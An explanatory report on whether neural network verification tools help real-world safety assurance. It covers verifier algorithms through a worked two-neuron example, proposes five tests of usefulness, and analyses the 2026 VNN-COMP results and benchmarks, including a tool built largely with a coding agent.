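# Are neural network verification tools practically useful for real-world safety assurance?

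## What a neural network verifier does, and five tests of usefulness

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. The network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for each possible label or a command to a motor. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them until the outputs fit a collection of examples. This produces a large table of numbers that an engineer cannot read the way they would read a program.

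Developers normally check a network by testing it on examples kept back from training. But *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the set of possible inputs is effectively infinite, so a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on the next input. Some failures are very close to inputs that the network handles correctly. For example, a change to an image too small for a person to notice can change the label the network gives it. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A verifier is meant to prove that one kind of bug is absent within one set of inputs.

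The idea of verifying neural networks dates back to about 2001, but before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) revived the field with *Reluplex*, a verifier that proved properties of networks with 300 neurons. According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), current tools can handle networks with millions of parameters.

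Claims about verifiers have grown as the tools have become faster. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), a case study on a problem of interest to Airbus, presents its results as showing that verification is useful in aviation and expects them to extend to other safety-critical fields. By contrast, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss the related practice of certifying that networks resist small perturbations. They argue that significant challenges stand between these techniques and meaningful deployment, and that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging the available schemes. Both papers could be right about different uses, but it is hard to tell without first looking at what a proof about a network contains.

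### The verification problem

Liu and colleagues put the problem in one line. Someone chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the verifier has to establish that

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y,

where f is the network. X and Y together form the property, or specification. In the field's annual competition, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, one network, one property and one time limit make up an "instance".

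A property can express knowledge of the task. The oldest benchmark in the field is a set of networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its properties, in which X is the set of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and Y is every output except the advice "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote that property.

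Local robustness is much more common and requires no knowledge of the task. It is defined for one image that the network classifies correctly and a small number ε, the perturbation radius. X contains every image that differs from the original by at most ε in each pixel, and Y contains every output in which the correct label still has the highest score. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, each pixel can independently become lighter or darker by up to 5% of the full range. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, X is a box in 784 dimensions. It contains infinitely many images, nearly all of which look to a person like the original with faint noise.

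A verifier can prove the property, produce a counterexample (a concrete input in X whose output falls outside Y), or return no verdict because its approximations were too coarse or it ran out of time. A tool is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. In practice, a complete tool can still hit its time limit and leave the property undecided, just as an incomplete tool can.

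The two definite verdicts require different amounts of trust. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but no comparable run can confirm a verdict of "proved", so the user has to trust the tool or some separate record of its reasoning.

Other programs only search for counterexamples, usually by changing an input step by step in whichever direction brings the output closer to a violation. This is called falsification. It takes little compute and is often effective, but it cannot prove that a property holds. Bunel and colleagues stress that verification requires a proof that no counterexample can exist, which is stronger than a search that finds none. The two approaches work well together. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) reports the share of test inputs for which its verifier succeeds and the share for which its search finds no counterexample.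 The true share of inputs for which the property holds must lie between the two, so a wide gap leaves it uncertain.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most verifiers were first developed for networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" when its input z is positive and "off" otherwise. Everything else in such a network is addition and multiplication by constants, so verification is difficult only because each neuron can be on or off.

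Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

If we test a few thousand points, the largest y we find will be close to 2, which is a fair estimate of its maximum. But if the safety limit is 2.5, no number of sampled outputs below 2 can rule out a spike above the limit somewhere between the samples. It would be rash to assume that a network with a million weights has no such spike.

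The crudest proof uses interval arithmetic. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but loose. y could reach 4 only if h1 and h2 were both 2 at the same input, but h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. Interval arithmetic can't rule this case out because it tracks each neuron's range separately and ignores that both neurons depend on the same x2.

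A better method keeps that dependence by bounding each neuron with a straight line. On the range from −2 to 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line that joins its two end points, (−2, 0) and (2, 2). That line is (z + 2)/2. Hence

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. The bound is still loose because the line lies above the true function. At the point (1, 0), for instance, both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but the line gives 1.5 for each.

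So the tool has proved a limit of 3, but it has neither proved a limit of 2.5 nor found a counterexample to it. To settle that, it must split the problem into cases.

Suppose the first neuron is off. Then h1 is zero and y = h2, which is at most 2, and this case is finished. Suppose instead that it is on. Then h1 equals x1 + x2 exactly, with no slack, but the line for h2 still gives only

y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

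This case needs another split. With the second neuron on as well, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at most 2. With the second neuron off, y = x1 + x2, which is also at most 2. Every case now has a bound of 2, and the input (1, 0) gives an output of exactly 2, so 2 is the true maximum.

| Method | Upper limit found for y | Is y ≤ 3? | Is y ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | undecided | undecided |
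| Straight-line bounds | 3 | proved | undecided |
| Straight-line bounds with case splits | 2 | proved | proved |

If the limit had been 1.9, no amount of bounding would have proved the property, and a single run of the network at (1, 0) would have disproved it.

### From the example to working tools

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer. For a neuron whose input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which gives the example's (z + 2)/2 when l is −2 and u is 2. The tool replaces every such neuron with its lines and works backwards from the output until it has one linear expression in the inputs alone, like x1 + 2 above. The largest and smallest values of a linear expression over a box are easy to find. The whole procedure takes roughly as much computation as running the network a number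 of times. Replacing neurons with lines adds slack, and slack added in an early layer widens the ranges in every later one.

Only some neurons need lines. If the limits show that z is never negative in X, the neuron is always on and copies its input. If z is never positive, the neuron is always off and outputs zero. Neurons that can be either on or off within X are called unstable, and only they cause slack. Both neurons in the example are unstable.

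The difficulty of a problem therefore depends on the size of X as well as the size of the network, since a small X leaves few neurons unstable. For one input to a 300-neuron network, Katz and colleagues' tool took 6 seconds to prove local robustness at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at a radius of 0.1. A claim that a verifier can handle networks of a certain size means little without the radius.

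Branch and bound splits an undecided problem into cases and bounds each one separately. The tool proves the property when every case has a good enough bound, and refutes it when any case yields a counterexample. It can split by fixing an unstable neuron on or off, as above, or by dividing the input set X into smaller pieces. Dividing X works when the network has few inputs, but not for images, because halving the range of one pixel out of thousands changes almost nothing.

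Each unstable neuron has two states, so in the worst case each additional one doubles the number of combinations to check. Ten of them give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In the example, one branch closed early, so three cases were enough instead of four. Real tools rely on such early closures. Katz and colleagues found that the depth of nested splits always stayed well below the 300 neurons in the network. The number of cases also depends heavily on which neuron is split next, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats that choice as decisive for the scalability of verification.

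Could a clever algorithm avoid the doubling altogether? Probably not. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which places it among a large family of problems for which no known method is fast in every case. Their argument converts a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three true-or-false statements be true. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a small piece of network computes

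1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. A final neuron adds up the clauses. An input that drives this sum up to the number of clauses solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. The network's inputs are real numbers, so values strictly between 0 and 1 could satisfy the network without solving the puzzle. The proof also didn't guarantee that a counterexample could be written down in a reasonable number of digits. In the repaired proof, one guesses which neurons are on and which are off instead of guessing the input, which leaves a linear problem that standard methods solve quickly. The verification problem remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single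 output. But if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, the problem becomes tractable however many weights there are. This matches practical experience, where the difficulty also comes from the ReLU neurons.

Early branch-and-bound tools passed each case to a general-purpose linear programming solver, which gives fairly tight bounds but is slow and makes poor use of graphics processors (GPUs). The leading tools now do almost everything with bound propagation on the GPU, where they can process thousands of cases at a time. Two additions made this switch possible.

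For an unstable neuron, any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(z), so the tool can use any of these lines as a lower bound. In the example, a slope of 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x1 ≥ −2, a slope of one half gives y ≥ x1 ≥ −1, and a slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adjust the slopes by gradient steps, the same technique used to train the networks. Because this also tightens the ranges in the middle layers, the final bounds can be tighter than those of a linear programming solver that takes those ranges as fixed. They measured a speed-up of about 30 times over a basic solver-based method.

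The other addition deals with a weakness that splitting exposes. In the case where both neurons are on, y = 2x1, and over the whole square of inputs that expression goes down to −2. Yet this case includes only the points where x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, and there y cannot be negative. Simple bound propagation has no place to put that information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, who explain the problem with practically the same pair of neurons, subtract a multiple β of each constraint:

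y ≥ 2x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

In this case the subtracted terms are never negative, so the inequality holds for any nonnegative β1 and β2. Setting both to 1 makes the right-hand side 0, which raises the bound from −2 to 0. The tool tunes these multipliers together with the slopes. On common benchmarks, this made complete verification up to a thousand times faster than solver-based branch and bound. The resulting program, α,β-CROWN, won the field's competition in 2021 and again in 2026. By 2026 it also used extra constraints, called cutting planes, to tighten the bounds. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this combination of linear bounds and branch and bound as the state of the art.

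### Five tests of practical usefulness

All this machinery answers the question that someone puts to it, about the X and Y that someone has chosen. Whether the answer helps to make an aircraft or a reactor safer depends mostly on things outside the algorithm. A verifier is practically useful for safety assurance to the extent that it passes five tests:

1. The property comes from a hazard or a requirement.
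2. The proof covers the conditions of use, and not just scattered test points.
3. The tool gives an answer, at acceptable cost, on the network that the operator will deploy.
4. The answer holds for the deployed code and hardware.
5. The result changes a decision: it finds a defect that testing missed, it replaces other evidence, or an assessor accepts it.

Turning a hazard into a property that a tool can check takes several people. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe a process that recent standards recommend. A safety engineer derives a requirement from a risk analysis, for example that a temperature must never exceed 60°C. A control engineer turns this into a concrete specification, and an expert in formal methods encodes it as a property the tool can read. The three use different technical language, misunderstandings are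 common, and they usually have to repeat the process several times before the property is right. Local robustness skips this process, which is much of its appeal to researchers, who can generate thousands of such properties from any labelled dataset. But it also means that nobody has established what accident a given ε is supposed to prevent. A known sensor error of two percent, for example, could justify a choice of ε, but copying a round number from an earlier benchmark does not.

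Aviation regulators seem to want networks checked against real requirements and across a wide range of conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises the initial guidance from EASA and the FAA, the European and American authorities. The regulators ask for verification against a formal specification based on requirements, and for evidence that the network behaves stably across its entire operational design domain, meaning the full range of conditions in which the system is meant to be used. The paper observes that formal proofs have so far given strong guarantees only for selected properties.

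The usual image benchmarks look weakest on coverage. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* explains why they use small boxes around known examples. Ideally, researchers would verify every "reasonable" input, but no one has defined what that means for a program that reads handwritten digits. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured how much those boxes cover on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Within every class, even the two most similar images were further apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 competition. Boxes around all the training images covered none of the test images.

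The distance in that comparison is a harsh measure. It records the largest change in any single pixel, so moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel already produces a value near 1. Even so, local robustness proofs, however many there are, do not establish what the network will do with the next digit that someone writes. Geng and colleagues propose to define X by the pattern of neurons that a class typically switches on. For the digit 1, they proved that no input with the chosen pattern can receive another label, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, have that pattern. This is a large improvement, but it describes the covered region by which neurons switch on, and an operator cannot translate that into lighting conditions or types of pen.

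X is easier to define for networks that take a few physical measurements, because an engineer can write down the range of each one. The risk is making X too large. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Cong Liu of Collins Aerospace notes that counterexamples outside the operational design domain are irrelevant to certification. Engineers often take the observed range of each input and allow every combination, but sensor readings on an aircraft move together, so many combinations never occur. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the observed points, which existing tools can accept as X. The next flight could still fall outside the hull, however. Someone who knows the aircraft has to choose between a larger X, which can produce false alarms, and a smaller one, which may leave out conditions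 the aircraft will meet.

The word "acceptable" is deliberately flexible, because how long a team can wait for a proof depends on its situation. A manufacturer that verifies one final network before a product launch can wait a week, but a team that retrains its network every night cannot. It matters more that the proof covers the network that goes into service. A proof about a smaller substitute, or about a version that developers trained specially to be easy to verify and then found too inaccurate to use, supports no claim about the product. Parameter counts are a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. For the reason shown in the worked example, a network with millions of weights and few unstable neurons may be easier to verify than a small one with a wide X.

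The example also assumed exact arithmetic, but computers usually round. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers examine a translation of the network into a standard exchange format and often treat its weights as ideal real numbers, while the deployed program computes with rounded ones. The format's documentation does not define some of its operations mathematically. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that the solvers inside some complete verifiers may contain shortcuts that break soundness. After proving a property of the mathematical function, someone therefore still has to argue or check that it holds for the deployed system.

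Even a proof that is relevant, wide, practical to obtain and faithful may change nothing if the developers would have shipped the same network without it. The Reluplex study gives an early borderline case. For one property of the collision avoidance networks, the tool found an input on which the network disagreed with the advice table it was meant to reproduce, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, so the verifier confirmed a known defect and supplied an exact input that exhibits it, which is still useful. As for acceptance, Liu calls formal verification a "promising means of compliance" with certification guidance, and the runway study reports that EASA expects it will "likely" become one. An assessor's signature on a particular proof would be much stronger evidence than these forecasts.

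Not every use has to pass all five tests in full. A counterexample is useful if it lies within the conditions of use and the deployed program reproduces it, even if the tool is unsound or has covered little of the domain. A team looking for bugs can therefore benefit from a verifier that would be inadequate for supporting a safety claim. A safety claim needs a proof, and the proof is only as good as the weakest answer to the questions of what X and Y are, where they came from, and which network the tool actually analyzed.

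## What the 2026 verification competition shows

Of the five tests, the one about getting an answer with an acceptable amount of computation is the easiest to measure. Researchers have measured it every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In July 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or about 94%. Engineers cannot take this figure as the chance that a verifier will settle a question about their own network, because the instances were chosen for comparing tools.

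### How the competition works

Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related instances. According to the VNN-COMP website, the proposer supplies the networks, the properties and a script that generates instances from a random seed, so the organisers can draw new ones for the final run. The teams that enter tools then vote. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half the teams want it there, and into the extended track if it gets at least one vote. Ladner and colleagues report that 2026 had 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones, and that the extended benchmarks had only 245 instances in total.

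The people who propose the benchmarks are largely the same people who vote on them. At least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks come from people who also entered a tool, and seven of those come from the α,β-CROWN team. Outside contributors include Collins Aerospace, which supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, and a group from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which supplied networks for running power grids. Operators and regulators have no vote. Tool builders know best which problems are hard for tools, so letting them choose the benchmarks is a sensible way to run a research contest, but it favours difficulty over usefulness.

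The organisers run every tool themselves, on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one with fewer processors and a GPU. The top eight tools in 2026 all ran on the same type of machine, which has 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The time limits for the instances in a benchmark should total at most six hours, but two benchmarks exceeded this. The limits across the regular track total 132 hours, an average of 141 seconds per instance. The limit per instance is 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier and 20 minutes for an image network with 138 million weights.

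A correct verdict earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong verdict costs 150 points, and no verdict scores zero. Suppose a tool has run out of ideas and its designers believe that the property holds with probability p. Answering "proved" anyway earns, on average,

10p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 150/160, or 93.75%. So bluffing rarely pays, provided that someone can expose it. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, and they count a "proved" as wrong only when another tool produces a valid counterexample.

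They then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the scores across benchmarks. A tool can therefore score 100 while leaving many instances unsolved, as α,β-CROWN did on one image benchmark by solving 38 of its 60 instances. The verifier NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier instances, but penalties for wrong verdicts reduced its score there to zero. Without them, it would have earned 89 points, just enough to take third place from PyRAT.

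### The leading tools

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Instances solved | Share of 3,373 | Score (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 94% | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92% | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79% | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78% | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple (ninth place) | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46% | 665.3 |

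A team led from the University of Illinois develops α,β-CROWN and publishes its code. Besides ReLU networks, the tool accepts transformers (the architecture behind language models) and functions such as sine and cosine. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, with each unstable neuron's on-or-off state represented by a 0-or-1 variable. Some benchmarks require this, so a company needs a Gurobi licence to reproduce the full result.

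PyRAT, from the French public research institute CEA-List, is closed source but has a free licence for academic research. It describes the possible values at each layer with zonotopes, which are sets built from a central point plus a sum of adjustable terms. In the two-neuron example of the previous section, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would share the term x2, so a zonotope preserves their dependence on the same input, which plain intervals lose. Its developers say that PyRAT also accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. This is unusual among fast verifiers, and it matters to anyone who must argue that a proof holds for the deployed code. PyRAT can handle larger networks on a GPU, but the developers claim the rounding guarantee only for ordinary processors.

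NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a search strategy taken from programs that solve logic puzzles. When the tool finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records a rule against it and never tries it again. Its developers, Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, stress that it needs no tuning for particular benchmarks. This may matter more to an industrial user than a slightly higher ranking.

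### Why 94% is not a success rate

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 13 of the 24 benchmarks completely, and 190 of its 209 failures fall on five image-classification benchmarks. It also solved every sentence-classifier instance, and these make up almost a third of the total. Leaving them out lowers its share of solved instances only to 91%, and giving each benchmark equal weight yields 93%. The weighting therefore makes little difference, but the way instances were selected for the benchmarks is a problem.

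Some proposers removed easy instances from their benchmarks. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image for which basic bound propagation already gives a proof. The winner solved 80% of the remaining CIFAR-100 instances, and it would have solved a larger share of randomly chosen images. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who proposed the 60-instance benchmark mentioned above, documented how much selecting hard instances raises the failure rate. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 5% timed out. He then selected the 60 instances so that 30% of them were timeouts. In the competition, with a limit of about 360 seconds, the same tool failed on 37% of them.

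Filtering can also make results harder to trust. For a benchmark of vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team discarded easy proofs and images for which a strong search finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN then proved 123 of the 200 remaining properties. ACT, which finished tenth overall, returned "proved" on all 200 and got the top score on this benchmark. It may have been right every time, but with the known counterexamples removed, the benchmark is unlikely to expose a tool that is wrong, as its proposers warn.

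Simplifying the benchmarks moves the figure in the opposite direction. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads, the units that relate different parts of the image to each other. Their proposers also replaced one standard operation with another that is easier to verify. The object-detection benchmark is based on YOLOv2, a well-known detector, but replaces most of it with a much smaller network that reads images of 52 by 52 pixels. A benchmark on database software replaces the original tree of small networks with one larger network, because most verifiers can't handle switching between networks. These choices are reasonable for researchers who want many tools to take part, but the resulting proofs are about substitutes for the real systems.

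The time limits also come from the competition's budget rather than an engineering schedule. One traffic-sign benchmark limited each instance to 480 seconds so that all 45 would fit into six hours. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and no tool proved any of the remaining nine. A manufacturer could run a verifier on each of those nine for a week.

Teams also have time to prepare. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled new benchmarks for May 8 and finished tools for June 30, more than seven weeks later. Many of the benchmarks have been public since 2022 or 2023. Teams choose their own settings, and the developers of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, say they tailor their approach to each benchmark. Where proposers use the random seeds, teams cannot tune to the exact instances, but they can still tune to the networks. An engineer who downloads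 a tool and runs it on a new network gets none of this preparation. The organisers list less tuning among their aims for future years.

### How much a simple tool can do

Kaulen also entered his own tool, SuperSimple, partly to see what a non-expert could achieve. It first tries falsification. If that finds nothing, it tries basic bound propagation, and then bound propagation with adjustable slopes. It never splits a problem into cases. In the previous section's worked example, it would have proved the limit of 3 but not 2.5. It ran without a GPU and still solved 1,551 instances, 46% of the track.

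SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many as the winner. A team that only wants to find faults in its network can therefore get most of the benefit from a short program and an ordinary computer. The years of work on branch and bound have mainly helped tools find proofs.

The 46% figure depends heavily on the sentence classifiers, which account for 823 of the 1,551. Without them, the share falls to 32%. The tool proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, as expected, because the proposers had removed the images that its method can prove. It solved 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers. Kaulen thinks a benchmark this easy is of little use for measuring progress, but the result is good news for someone who runs a malware filter, because it means that proofs about such networks can take little compute.

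### Vibecheck

Second place went to Vibecheck, a tool that did not exist a few months earlier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a person tells a model what they want and the model writes the code. Bak described the experience in a blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding* (July 2026).

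Vibecheck solved 56 fewer instances than the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 429 more than PyRAT. It earned or shared the top score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN did so on 21. Only Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN proved any of the stability properties in a benchmark on drone control. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, Bak's older verifier, which solved 1,378 instances and came eleventh. The comparison is not quite fair to nnenum, because it ran without a GPU and took part in only about half of the benchmarks. But Vibecheck's support for more kinds of network is part of what the agent built in two months.

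Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, adjustable slopes and integer programming, all of which other groups had already published, often with code. Wehbe and Bak describe only one component, a GPU solver for branch and bound, as "maybe new". The result therefore shows that two people with an agent can now turn the literature into a tool close to the state of the art, but not that AI has found a better way to verify networks. A company whose network contains an operation that no public verifier supports might no longer have to wait for a university group to add it.

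It is less clear whether anyone should rely on such a tool for a safety case. A verifier's proofs are only as trustworthy as its code, and a person who lets a model write most of the code may never have read it closely. The competition offers some reassurance, since the organisers recorded no wrong verdict for Vibecheck in the regular track. It also answered correctly on all 100 instances of SAT ReLU, a benchmark made from logic puzzles, for which the proposer knows the right answers. But both agents and people use public benchmarks to test their code during development, and a bug that no benchmark triggers can survive. A manufacturer could use Vibecheck's counterexamples today, but its proofs would need some independent check.

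### Have the tools improved since 2025?

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 regular-track instances in 2026, 23% more than the 2,575 it solved in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), but the track also grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. Seven of the eight added benchmarks had been in the extended track in 2025, and the other was Kaulen's new one. All 16 regular-track benchmarks from 2025 returned in 2026, at least by name, so we can add up the 2026 results for those alone.

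| Tool | 2025, regular track (16 benchmarks) | 2026, the same 16 by name | 2026, all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 2,615 | 3,164 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 2,319 | 2,637 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 2,385 | 2,679 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 1,903 | 1,991 |

The winner's gain shrinks to 40 instances, or less than 2%, and even that may not be progress. The two competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, yet its total on these benchmarks fell by 118. If the listing is right, the drop came from changes in the measurement, not the tool. Proposers had issued new versions of two benchmarks and removed a network from a third, and the organisers had changed how they check counterexamples. Such changes can easily produce a difference of 40.

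PyRAT and NNV gained far more, 293 and 802 instances respectively. Better algorithms can't account for all of PyRAT's gain, because it moved to a machine with a GPU and had skipped one of the benchmarks in 2025. NNV used the same type of machine in both years, so its gain is harder to attribute to hardware. But only these two tools moved closer to the winner. The other tools that took part in both years, NeuralSAT, CORA, nnenum and SobolBox, all solved fewer instances of the 16 benchmarks than in 2025.

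Rankings cover more years but are less informative. NeuralSAT came second in 2024, according to George Mason University's *George Mason’s ROARS lab retains its ranking as a leader* (2025), second again in 2025, and fourth in 2026. Scores can't establish whether the tools have improved either, because the organisers rescale them against the best tool of the same year, so they could stay the same even if every tool became twice as good.

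The older benchmarks also leave little room to show improvement. In 2026, these 16 benchmarks contained 2,709 instances, and α,β-CROWN left only 94 unsolved. The organisers also stopped giving a bonus for speed in 2025. That year, the α,β-CROWN team introduced a method that discards parts of the input set it has already dealt with, and reported that this cut the total running time on one family of control problems by more than half. Such a saving could decide whether verification is feasible for a project, but it earns no points unless it brings an instance under its time limit.

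Over a longer period, the tools have clearly improved. The collision avoidance networks and their properties date from 2017, when single proofs could take days and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. It is hard to tell from the competition how much the best tool has improved in the last year or two. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose scored benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

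### A language that can state more properties

The clearest change in 2026 is in the properties that users can ask a verifier to check. The competition specifies these properties in a format called VNN-LIB. The first version had no precisely defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. As Cordeiro and colleagues had argued, it also left out many useful properties. Users could set limits on a network's inputs and on its outputs, but they could not relate inputs to outputs, or write properties that involved two networks or one network run on two different inputs.

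Proposers had found ways around this. Researchers at Stony Brook wanted to check that a controller for a taxiing aircraft stays close to a simpler linear formula. The permitted output then depends on the input, so they added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. The power grid benchmark checks physical equations that contain sines and cosines, and its proposers built those equations into the network. Both methods work, but the verifier has to analyse a network that nobody will deploy, and an error in the conversion would undermine the proof.

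VNN-LIB 2.0, released in May 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made programs for reading it in several programming languages. A single property can now refer to several networks and contain nonlinear formulas. One can ask, for instance, whether two networks f and g always give nearly the same output:

for all x in X, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ.

A manufacturer that has compressed a network to fit a small onboard computer, or retrained it after a fault, could use such a proof to carry over evidence about the old version. One can also ask whether an output only ever rises when an input rises:

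for all x and x′ in X with x ≤ x′, f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Engineers often know how a quantity should respond to a change in an input even when they can't say what its exact value should be. For example, an estimate of wear should not fall when the recorded load goes up.

All the regular benchmarks came with a version in the new format, and four benchmarks in the extended track used it exclusively. The organisers had not yet published descriptions of these four, but the names of two suggest that they test the properties just described on collision avoidance networks. On the one that apparently compares networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, 46 of them with a proof. PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck 38, and only one other tool solved any. On the one about rising outputs, all 50 properties were false, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. Support for the new format is still limited on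 other benchmarks, where tools used the old format whenever the new one contained something they could not handle.

### Where the properties come from

A better language for writing requirements is useful only if someone has a requirement to express. The 24 regular benchmarks can be sorted by where their properties come from, though the boundaries between categories are partly a matter of judgement. The organisers had no description of the malware benchmark, so it is classified by its application.

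| Origin of the property | Benchmarks | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement on a physical system | Collision avoidance, remaining life of aircraft parts, power grid limits, safety certificates for controllers, drone stability | 409 | 408 |
| Other functional requirement, or a step in a larger proof | Database and video-streaming software, taxiing controller, generated camera images | 275 | 274 |
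| Sentences and their paraphrases | Filters for chatbots | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Robustness near given inputs | Eleven benchmarks, nearly all on images | 1,297 | 1,091 |
| Tests of the verifiers themselves | Logic puzzles, random networks, hidden counterexamples, artificially hardened networks | 312 | 311 |

Only about one in eight instances checks a property based on what a physical system must do. The winner solved all but one of these, and 206 of its 209 failures were on robustness properties. So tool speed is no longer the main obstacle for networks with a few measured inputs and a written requirement, but such requirements are scarce and someone has to write them.

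The robustness group includes some tasks that matter for safety, such as reading traffic signs, but the perturbation sizes are seldom based on a hazard. One benchmark does define its perturbations physically, as movements of a robot's camera. The leading tools proved 93 of its 100 properties and refuted six, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera shakes when a robot drives across a room. There is a stronger reason to verify the chatbot filters, since one of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, a question EU law requires a chatbot to answer truthfully. But each input set is a box around computer-generated paraphrases of one sentence, and proving a property over these boxes does not show that they cover what users type.

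Even in the first group, the benchmarks do not always match the real requirement. The limits on power lines and voltages are real, but the proposers concede that their changes to the electrical load do not exactly follow physical laws, and they chose the size of the changes so that a simple search would find no violation. The drone benchmark tests stability in randomly chosen rings around the target state. The safety certificates come closest to what a regulator would want, because each property covers the whole bounded range of states in which the controller operates, but there are only 12, and half turned out to be false.

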